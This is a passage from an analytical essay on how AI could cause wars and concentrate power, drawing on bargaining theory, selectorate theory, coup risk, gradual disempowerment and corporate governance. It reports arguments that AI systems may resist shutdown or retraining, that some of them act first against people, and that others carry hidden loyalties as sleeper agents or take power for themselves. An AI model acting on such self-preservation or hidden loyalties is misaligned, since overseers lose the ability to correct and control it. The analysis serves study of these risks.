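If A waits, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. Now suppose that A's chance of winning falls to 10 percent in the second period. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B has no need to offer it anything. Waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.95 × 0 = 1.00.

A therefore fights now. If its chance of winning falls only to 70 percent, B still has to offer it 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the second period to prevent a war. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.57, so A settles. A fights if its chance would fall below about 58 percent. These figures assume that B makes the offer in the second period and gives A no more than it has to. With the steeper fall, even a better deal would not prevent war, because B would give up at most 0.2, which raises the value of waiting only to 1.19.

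Both countries would prefer peace if B could make a binding promise. Suppose B gave A the whole prize now and promised it half the prize in the second period. A would get 1.475, slightly more than from war, and B would get 0.475 instead of the 0.29 it would get from war. But B could keep everything in the second period, and A could not stop it. A knows this in advance, so it would not rely on the promise.

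In this example, the damage from war and doubt about the shift in power can each keep the peace. If the damage A suffered from war exceeded 0.56, a little over half of one period's prize, A would wait even though its chance of winning was about to fall to 10 percent. If its chance instead stays at 80 percent, waiting is worth up to 1.67. When A thinks this might happen, it will attack only if it puts the probability of the fall to 10 percent at about 31 percent or more.

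### Would a country attack data centers?

Country A in the example could be a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable by building an advanced AI system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how American adversaries might fear that the United States will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and use it to threaten their survival. Such an advantage is a lasting ability to get what one wants in every area of power. Attacking first could then look worthwhile to these adversaries despite the risk of nuclear war. Researchers disagree widely on how likely such an attack is.

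Skeptics doubt that the shift in power would be large enough to cause a war. To escape nuclear deterrence, a country has to find or stop almost all of its enemy's weapons, so that it can bear the expected damage from retaliation. Patell and Guest cite an analysis by Coates, who finds this unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to track submarines or intercept every missile, even by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Other analysts expect spies to soon steal any advantage. If the skeptics are right, the weaker country keeps enough bargaining power to wait, and a war would do the attacker too much damage.

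But leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe, so a country might strike because of a shift in power that was never going to happen. Leaders may also misread who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A declining nuclear power might respond to its fears by automating its launch decisions, which could start a war by mistake. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this kind of automation.

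The two-period example may overstate the temptation to bomb data centers. In the example, a war permanently settles who gets the prize. Bombs would destroy chips and buildings, but the victim would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models, so the attacker might gain only a year or two. On the other hand, an attacker that expected only a limited response, perhaps wrongly, might think that striking a few buildings would bring it much less harm than a full war.

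### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that fear of preventive attack could itself keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the AI data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. They argue that no rival would accept that prospect, so each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

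The threats could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centers or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies, suggests that such a standoff may be the default. A country might resort to sabotage because it fears that its rival will control a powerful AI, or that its rival will lose control of one. In the two-period example, successful deterrence would keep A's chance of winning at 80 percent. Waiting would be worth up to 1.67, so A would have no reason to start a war.

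The precedents show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but not that the threat of mutual sabotage creates a stable standoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, and American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear program. In none of these cases did both sides hold back because each could ruin the other's project, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the operations against it.

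MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Countries can watch the construction of a data center from space, but they may miss a better algorithm running on chips already in place. They would also have to agree on how much progress should trigger an attack. If the limit is vague, one country may cross it by accident, or a nervous rival may strike too early.

The ability to sabotage rival AI projects may not last either. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, while a race speeds them up. But they warn that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible and that AI projects may become resistant to cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as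 a last resort, but in this situation the milder options would no longer work. Powell's problem would then return, because a country that expects to lose its means of sabotage next year has a reason to use them now.

### Promises of restraint

Deterrence is meant to prevent the shift in power. A country that stands to gain power could also try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse it. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. The simplest is a public pledge. A president who broke it would lose credibility at home and abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop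 pretending.

Even a sincere promise might not last, because a later government could have different aims. A stronger guarantee would make abuse difficult no matter who was in charge. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and building chips that prevent an AI system from having certain capabilities. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

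A promise could prevent a war even if it is only partly convincing. In the two-period example, A attacks if it thinks a disastrous fall in its power has a probability of 40 percent, but waits if it thinks the probability is 25 percent. A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI might help by monitoring arms control agreements or giving countries new ways to bind themselves, and that rapid growth could remove much of the scarcity that rivals fight over.

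### People and AI systems as rivals

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems. They build on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed. His example is a robot built only to win at chess. More computing power would help it win and being switched off would stop it from playing, so unless its designers take special care, it may break into other machines and resist its owners. It would do this because it needed the same chips and electricity as everyone else, not because it hated anyone.

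Omohundro's argument depends on what kind of system people build. A program that completes a limited task and stops has little use for extra resources. The argument applies better to systems that make their own plans and pursue long-term goals. Even then, competition for electricity need not end in violence, just as a dispute between two states need not, so Fearon's question of why the sides would fight instead of bargaining applies here too.

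In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's and Powell's reasoning to argue that bargains between people and AI systems would be especially fragile. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it makes decisions, so each side may misjudge the other. The system's abilities could also increase suddenly. If people are in A's position in the two-period example and expect their chance of winning a conflict with AI to fall from 80 to 10 percent, they have reason to shut the system down while they can. Even as AI as a whole gets stronger, a particular AI system may also be in A's position because its developer may retrain or replace it within months. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in capability, measuring them better and giving AI systems a part in democratic institutions.

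Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model people and an AI system with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can leave the other alone or try to disable it. They argue that a law against needlessly harming AI systems would do little, because it would not give either side enough reason to keep the peace. They would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then earn resources by working for people, and both sides would lose that trade if they fought.

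If trade added 2 to the value of joint restraint in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, joint restraint would be worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from attacking a player who holds back. The game would then be an assurance game, so the rights would work only if both sides trusted them.

### Objections to bargaining with AI systems

Bargaining makes sense between parties whose goals are already fixed, but developers have at least some influence over an AI system's goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that property rights are a way to reward good results. Giving an AI system property therefore amounts to choosing its reward function, the measure of success used in its training. Granting property is unnecessary if the developer can choose the right reward, and does not solve the problem if the developer cannot. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with cases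 where the developer has already failed to get the reward right, so the objection is strongest for systems that developers can still correct.

Rights could also make AI systems harder to correct. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes a worry among experts that AI rights would outlaw the switch people need to stop a dangerous system. It replies that courts routinely balance conflicting human rights, and that fair legal procedures could allow both AI rights and an off-switch. That may work if the system does nothing dangerous before the court rules. In an emergency, people might have to act before any court could, and the law would have to permit that in advance.

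*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems without rights will pretend to share human values and "quietly plot the takeover". It proposes giving them the right to modify themselves and protecting them from any interference without their consent. People could then no longer retrain a system or switch it off against its will. The proposal would therefore cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent, unless having rights reliably made AI systems friendlier.

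The commitment problem is the most serious difficulty because it also applies to the AI system's promises. Courts can enforce a contract against an AI system only while people have the power to carry out the courts' rulings. If the system later became much more powerful, it would keep the contract only if it still gained from trading with people or had come to value keeping its word. People might still have something to sell, since even a more capable partner can gain by leaving some work to others. But the system could gain more by taking the land, chips and electricity that people use.

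It is also unclear who would be making the promise. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model and retrain it to have different goals, and the next version may not honor an agreement made with the last. Patell and Guest see a similar problem with governments, whose aims can change when new people take office. States at least have treaties, and successors that accept their predecessors' obligations, but nobody has yet built institutions that would hold a new AI model to an old model's agreements.

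## The case that AI puts power in fewer hands

Within a country, the powerful have often kept their bargains with weaker groups because they needed those groups to cooperate. Rulers need soldiers and officials, owners need workers, and all of these people can refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will remove this check on power by doing these people's work.

### What a refusal can stop

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and tried to take power. They wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals cannot be relied on, since two years earlier Chinese soldiers had obeyed orders to clear protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square by force. But anyone who plans to seize power has to worry that soldiers will refuse.

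Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten army units all obey, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace five of the units, the chance rises to 33 percent. If they replace eight, it rises to 64 percent. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders therefore becomes a weaker check on coups well before AI replaces all of them. Real units also watch each other, and one that expects the rest to obey will probably obey too, so replacing some units with AI could make the remaining human units more likely to obey.

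Partial replacement can also give the remaining people more leverage. If an automated army cannot run without a few hundred engineers, a strike by those engineers would stop all of it. The argument that AI concentrates power is strongest for AI that can do nearly everything, including its own maintenance.

### What happens when a ruler needs fewer people

Selectorate theory describes how a ruler's policies depend on how many people the ruler has to please. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). (Bruce is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote the model of AI companies racing to AGI.) The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen generals and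 police chiefs in a military dictatorship.

A ruler can buy support in two ways. Private favors, such as cash or a monopoly on imports, go only to the coalition, so if it has *W* members, each dollar gives each member 1/*W* dollars. Public goods, such as roads and courts, benefit everyone, and each dollar is worth *v* dollars to each person. The coalition prefers private favors when 1/*W* is larger than *v*, which means when

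*W* < 1/*v*.

If *v* is 0.001, the switch comes at 1,000 people. Here is what each coalition member gets when the ruler spends 1 million dollars:

| Size of the winning coalition | From private favors | From public goods |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $20 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose a ruler can spend $1 million on roads that are worth $1,000 to each resident, or divide the money among the supporters needed to stay in power. With 50,000 supporters, each would receive only $20, so the roads are worth 50 times as much to them. If AI cuts the number of supporters the ruler needs to 50, each would receive $20,000, or 20 times what the roads are worth to them, and the ruler has no political reason to pay for roads. Everyone else then loses $1,000 for each million the ruler moves from roads to private favors, although they need roads as much as before and the country is no poorer.

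The numbers are illustrative, and a *v* of 0.001 is generous. In a country of 10 million people, it would mean that 1 million dollars of public goods produced benefits worth 10 billion dollars. With a *v* of 0.00001, the switch would come at a coalition of 100,000 people, and even the larger coalition in the table would prefer favors. In the full theory, each extra dollar spent on public goods or favors brings less benefit than the last, so rulers mix the two and shift gradually towards favors as the coalition shrinks.

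A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal. If a member helps a challenger win, the challenger may then pick other supporters. In the theory, the member's chance of a place in the new coalition is the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. With a selectorate of 1 million people, that chance is 5 percent for a coalition of 50,000 and 0.005 percent for a coalition of 50. Members of the small coalition have a lot to lose by defecting, so the ruler can pay them less of the budget and keep more.

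Political scientists disagree about how well the theory fits the data. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the statistical evidence for the effect of coalition size (*W*) disappears when the analysis properly controls for democracy. Elections, courts and a free press may protect people in ways that *W* does not measure. The theory also assumes that a ruler always needs some people's support. With enough AI, the coalition could shrink to the few people able to instruct the systems or switch them off. Each of them would be a serious danger to the ruler until the ruler could do without them too.

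### A sudden seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI developers are best placed to do it. The report identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

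One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. A leader's desire for obedience and an army's hurry to get the robots could lead to this even if nobody was planning a coup when the country bought them.

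Someone inside a developer might also secretly give its AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they favor one person while appearing to serve the public. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, this loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that an army uses. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. These experiments show that concealment is possible in principle, but not that a loyalty could survive several generations of training and testing.

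Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves. They would have better advice than their opponents on strategy, propaganda and gaps in the constitution, and they could develop weapons without employing people who might alert the public. This could happen even if neither the army nor the government had adopted AI.

All three developments require AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. In an April 2025 report, Forethought wrote that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, though plausible within 5 or 10 years. Forethought gave no probability for a coup, but argued that the risk would be significant if nobody acted and could become very low if developers and governments prepared.

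A coup with AI could be worse than earlier coups because the resulting regime could last longer. Dictators eventually grow old, and they have usually had to keep paying their allies. A ruler with enough AI could replace those allies and ignore strikes, and might leave behind systems that pursue the ruler's goals indefinitely. If the country also had the world's most advanced AI, its new rulers might dominate other countries. This chain of events is speculative, and the ruler might also lose control of the AI. Forethought points out that a system with hidden goals of its own could help someone seize power and then take that power for itself.

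### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose power without anyone attempting or wanting a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. AI that replaces people would weaken both their control over these systems and the systems' dependence on them.

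A person can reliably buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, people no longer earn wages to buy the coffee. Each company would still have good reasons to replace its workers, since AI systems work without rest and a company can copy them at will, while a person takes years to train. A company that insisted on human staff and human supervision would lose customers to one that did not. As people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them will train for it, which makes replacing the remaining workers more attractive.

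AI could provide more and more of the art, news, arguments and companionship that people now get from each other. So far, ideas have had to pass through human minds to spread, which has limited how far a culture could drift from what people care about. If AI systems write and select most of what people read, that limit weakens.

The central issue for the state is tax revenue. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital, such as profits, at 20 percent. If wages make up 53 percent of national income, workers provide 63 percent of the revenue. If wages fall to 10 percent of income, workers provide only 14 percent. The government then depends mainly on whoever owns the AI, and it has less reason to pay for schools and hospitals that keep workers productive. The government needs citizens even less if AI also does the work of its officials and soldiers.

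People would presumably notice some of this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three changes would be hard to stop because they reinforce each other. A state could pass laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that gain from AI would have more money each year to influence politicians and public opinion. In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford basic necessities. Power might end up with AI systems that nobody effectively directs, rather than with any group of people.

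This argument requires weaker assumptions about AI than the coup scenario, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability or a conspiracy. But it requires stronger assumptions about society, namely that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that voters could not correct the drift in time. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to recognize how much institutions' dependence on people matters, because nobody has seen a society without it. Evidence on wages and oil revenue provides a partial test of the argument.

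### Workers' share of American income

If AI is already displacing workers on a large scale, labor's share of national income should be falling. In the United States, it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). It was 53.7 percent one quarter earlier and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000.

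The timing of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income does not fit AI well. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share peaking at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and staying mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So most of the fall since 2000 had happened by about 2010, long before companies could replace office workers with language models. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

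Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had added some jobs. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he thinks the future depends heavily on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that small businesses use to grow. If a handful of companies win, their owners could take most of the gains, and labor's share of income would continue to fall.

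The labor share is also an imperfect measure of power. A worker who earns less can still strike, and many workers own some capital through their pensions. A share of 52.8 percent means that American businesses still depend on human work for most of what they produce. To support the argument about gradual disempowerment, the share would have to keep falling well below its range since 2010, and companies in many industries would have to be raising output while employing fewer people at the same time.

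### Countries that live off oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Producing oil takes few workers, and a state that owns it can pay for an army and a bureaucracy with little money from taxpayers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such states should be less democratic than others.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after allowing for income and other differences. This was also true outside the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. He found some support for several explanations, including that oil-rich governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces the demand for a say in government,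 and that they can afford larger security forces.

Comparing countries can mislead, because a country may be authoritarian for older reasons unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases back to the 19th century, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and a government that taxed or owned AI companies would resemble the oil states after the 1970s more than those before.

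Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries. It already had strong elections, courts and unions when the money arrived, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. The United States and Europe would also have democratic institutions in place when advanced AI arrived, so Norway may be a more relevant comparison for them than a monarchy that discovered oil before it had a parliament.

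The comparison with oil may still understate the danger. Oil replaces citizens as a source of government revenue, but even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. Norway's economy also kept employing nearly all of its people, who could have gone on strike against a government that tried to abolish elections. AI could replace citizens as a source of both revenue and labor. Kuwait shows that a government that does not need its people's money can treat many of them well while giving them limited political power. But because oil states still need their people's work, they are not evidence of how a government would behave if it needed neither.

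### Who controls Anthropic

Like governments, the leaders of a frontier developer could gain power from AI. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 revealed in unusual detail who controls such a company. Anthropic calls its control structure "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before a public share sale.

| Holder | Vote on general matters | Directors it can elect |
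|---|---|---|
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | Three of seven, by outvoting the other shareholders |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | 49.9% | None against the founders' wishes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | None | None |

The 50.1 percent of votes held by Anthropic's founders comes from a single share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute this voting power, and that the founders can give away almost all of their other shares without losing it. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding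 company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust is a separate body that Anthropic intends to be independent and free of financial interest in the company. It has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company completed its prospectus. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust's majority on the board may not give it final control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

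Seven founders and four trustees therefore choose the whole board. Investors who paid nearly $120 billion for shares in the public offering and a private sale alongside it cannot outvote them. Investors who wanted faster growth would therefore have trouble forcing the company to cut back on safety, but shareholders also could not stop the founders and trustees from making a bad decision or abusing the company's technology. Suppliers have some influence because their contracts let them withhold financing if the company misses certain conditions.

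Anthropic's ownership is also a small-scale example of wealth without influence. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. These stakes are worth many billions of dollars, but neither owner has general voting rights. If the public received shares in AI companies, it could be in the same position.

Employees can have more power over a company than its share structure suggests. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Their threat defeated the board's check on the company's leader, but employees could equally use this power to check a leader themselves. They have it only while the company cannot do without them, and it may need them less as AI takes over more of their work.

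### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could refuse a government the way a soldier can. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their contracts forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human involvement. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all limits and allow "all lawful uses".

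According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

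Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The California court ruled on August 27 that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after calling it a security risk, which would have made little sense if they had truly feared sabotage.

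A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of a parallel blacklisting under another law. In April it refused to suspend the measure, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the blacklisting by a vote of 2 to 1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the president in three major cases since 2018.

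The government's supporters think the company was the one trying to take power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Unlike the president and Congress, Anthropic's founders were not elected. Power would also be concentrated if a few companies could decide which wars a government may fight or which policing methods it may use. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replies that the appeals ruling leaves every American company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

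Neither side disputes that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. Its only power was to withhold its agreement, and the Pentagon could turn to other developers. A soldier who refuses an order is in a similar position if another soldier is willing to carry it out. The dispute also went to the courts, which had not settled it nine months after it began.

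The case is evidence against the fear that AI companies will soon become more powerful than the state. A government can buy from a competitor, cut a company off from its customers or threaten to take over its services by law. But the people who run the government hold these powers, so using them to control AI companies may move the danger of a coup from chief executives to heads of state.

### Could rival developers or law-abiding AI prevent a coup?

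Competition between developers makes it less likely that one company or official has AI that nobody else can match. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, and it recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best models.

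Buying AI from several suppliers helps prevent a coup only if the plotter needs all of their systems. Suppose an army uses AI from three developers, and each system independently has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs all three systems to be loyal to the same person, the chance is at most 0.8 percent. If one disloyal system is enough, the chance rises to 49 percent, because each additional system could be the disloyal one. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. The benefit of several suppliers therefore depends on whether the loyal systems would actively resist and whether the developers work independently.

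Competition between AI developers can also weaken a refusal, as the Pentagon dispute showed. If one developer refuses a leader's orders, the leader can give the contract to a less scrupulous one. A rule that applied to all developers would prevent this, but it would have to come from the same government whose orders it was meant to limit.

A more promising idea is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. They could be more reliable than soldiers in this respect, because an officer may give in to threats or to fear for their family, while a well-trained AI system and all its copies would refuse every time. If all ten units in the earlier example were AI systems that reliably refused to take part in a coup, the coup could not succeed. Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that follow the law, and the public will probably demand that military systems do so.

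A safeguard built into a model can be removed from every copy at once. A leader who wants 100,000 soldiers to obey has to win over many of them, but with AI the leader may only need to retrain one model or switch to a version without the safeguard. Rules about following the law are also hard to specify, because coups often begin with orders whose legality is disputed, and a president who controls the legislature may be able to make them legal. Forethought therefore wants outside experts to audit models for hidden loyalties and developers to write down how their systems should respond to conflicting orders. It also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The contractual limits in the Pentagon dispute did none of this, because Claude itself did not enforce them.

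An AI system that can refuse its commanders' orders may also refuse by mistake, and may be harder for people to correct. Limiting refusal to a few clear cases, such as orders to help overthrow an elected government, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

### Could laws share the wealth?

The usual answer to the loss of wages is redistribution. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, or give each citizen shares in AI companies. If AI made the economy much larger, people could live better without working than they do in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, and include it in their milder scenario, but they object that an income doesn't give people influence. People who live on state payments have a strong interest in keeping them, but can no longer threaten to stop working if the state cuts those payments.

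Citizens face the same commitment problem here as the declining country. Once a government no longer needs their work, only its laws and values make it keep a promise to share the wealth from AI. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of voting rights in 19th-century Europe in a similar way in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their account, elites who feared a revolution could not calm the poor by promising to share wealth later, because the poor knew that the fear would pass. Giving them the vote made the promise believable. If that is how democracy began, an army of machines that made revolution hopeless would remove one of the reasons elites have to accept it.

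But people often keep political influence after their economic leverage is gone. Retired people cannot strike, yet governments in many democracies protect pensions more carefully than almost anything else because retirees vote in large numbers. In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico also offered a different history of the franchise, arguing that British elites extended it partly because they wanted politicians to provide public goods instead of patronage. If elites have their own reasons to share power, they might keep sharing it.

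The example of retired people is only partly reassuring. Their votes count because officials tally them honestly, judges enforce the result and soldiers accept it, and because most of these people expect to retire one day. If AI did all of that work, the protection would depend on how developers had designed the AI systems and who could change them.

Forethought, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, therefore wants governments and companies to agree on safeguards while power is still widely spread. It argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards now, because none of them can be sure of ending up in control. That reason weakens as soon as one leader is clearly ahead.

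## The case that institutions respond too slowly

Safeguards against a seizure of power, limits on a race and treaties between rivals work only if governments and companies adopt them in time. Institutions can act too late even when their members are competent and well informed. Gridlock is a lasting failure of institutions to act on a problem that most of their members agree exists.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) calls slow governance a "risk multiplier" because it determines whether a government can detect and reduce other harms before they become entrenched. Liu writes about robots and other AI systems with bodies. In one example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack them. Every worker still has a job, so employment statistics miss the change in their work and perhaps their wages. Once officials notice,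 they need time to respond, and any help takes still longer to reach the workers.

### Four causes of gridlock

In *Gridlock* (2013), the political scientists Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued that countries find it harder to cooperate partly because they used to cooperate so well. According to openDemocracy's summary of the book, postwar institutions helped keep the peace between great powers, which let trade and industry spread. Countries became more dependent on each other, and more of them became powerful enough to matter. The world therefore needs more cooperation than it did in 1945, and it needs it from more governments. Hale, Held and Young trace gridlock to four causes, some of which fit AI better than others.

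International institutions also respond slowly because more powers now have to agree. After the Second World War, the United States could essentially write the rules of the world economy, with some advice from Britain and other allies. After the financial crisis of 2008, it needed the G20, a group of large economies. This cause of delay applies less to AI than to climate change. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, American and Chinese developers made almost nine-tenths of the notable AI models of 2024, so an agreement between two governments could cover most leading developers. More governments would need to take part if developers elsewhere caught up.

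The problems have also become harder. Early trade talks mostly concerned tariffs on manufactured goods, while later ones had to address health standards, labor rules and other domestic matters. AI rules reach at least as far into domestic life, since hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same model. A treaty that limited AI training might also require inspectors to check what a rival runs in its data centers, which is more intrusive than counting missile silos from space.

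Existing institutions are rigid because their founders gave the strongest countries of the time special rights and rarely planned for shifts in power. At the United Nations Security Council, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block a binding decision, so either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could stop a resolution on AI. Frontier developers know the most about the technology but have no vote there.

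The last cause is fragmentation. The world had 37 intergovernmental organizations in 1909 and 7,608 by 2011, counting their offshoots. Their mandates can conflict, and they compete for money and attention. For AI, Europe already has a code of practice, the G7 group of rich democracies has a reporting framework, and China has a safety framework. A developer may have to satisfy several sets of requirements, or may move to a country with weaker ones. But governments that do not coordinate can try different rules and see which work.

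Gridlock does not always last. In 2013, Hale, Held and Young's leading example of it was the failure of climate talks. Two years later, governments reached the Paris Agreement by letting each country choose its own target, although countries that miss their targets face no penalty. Hale and Held (2018) argue that gridlock reinforces itself because badly managed globalization provokes a backlash that further weakens international institutions. But they also found exceptions and describe seven ways through or beyond gridlock.

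### Veto players

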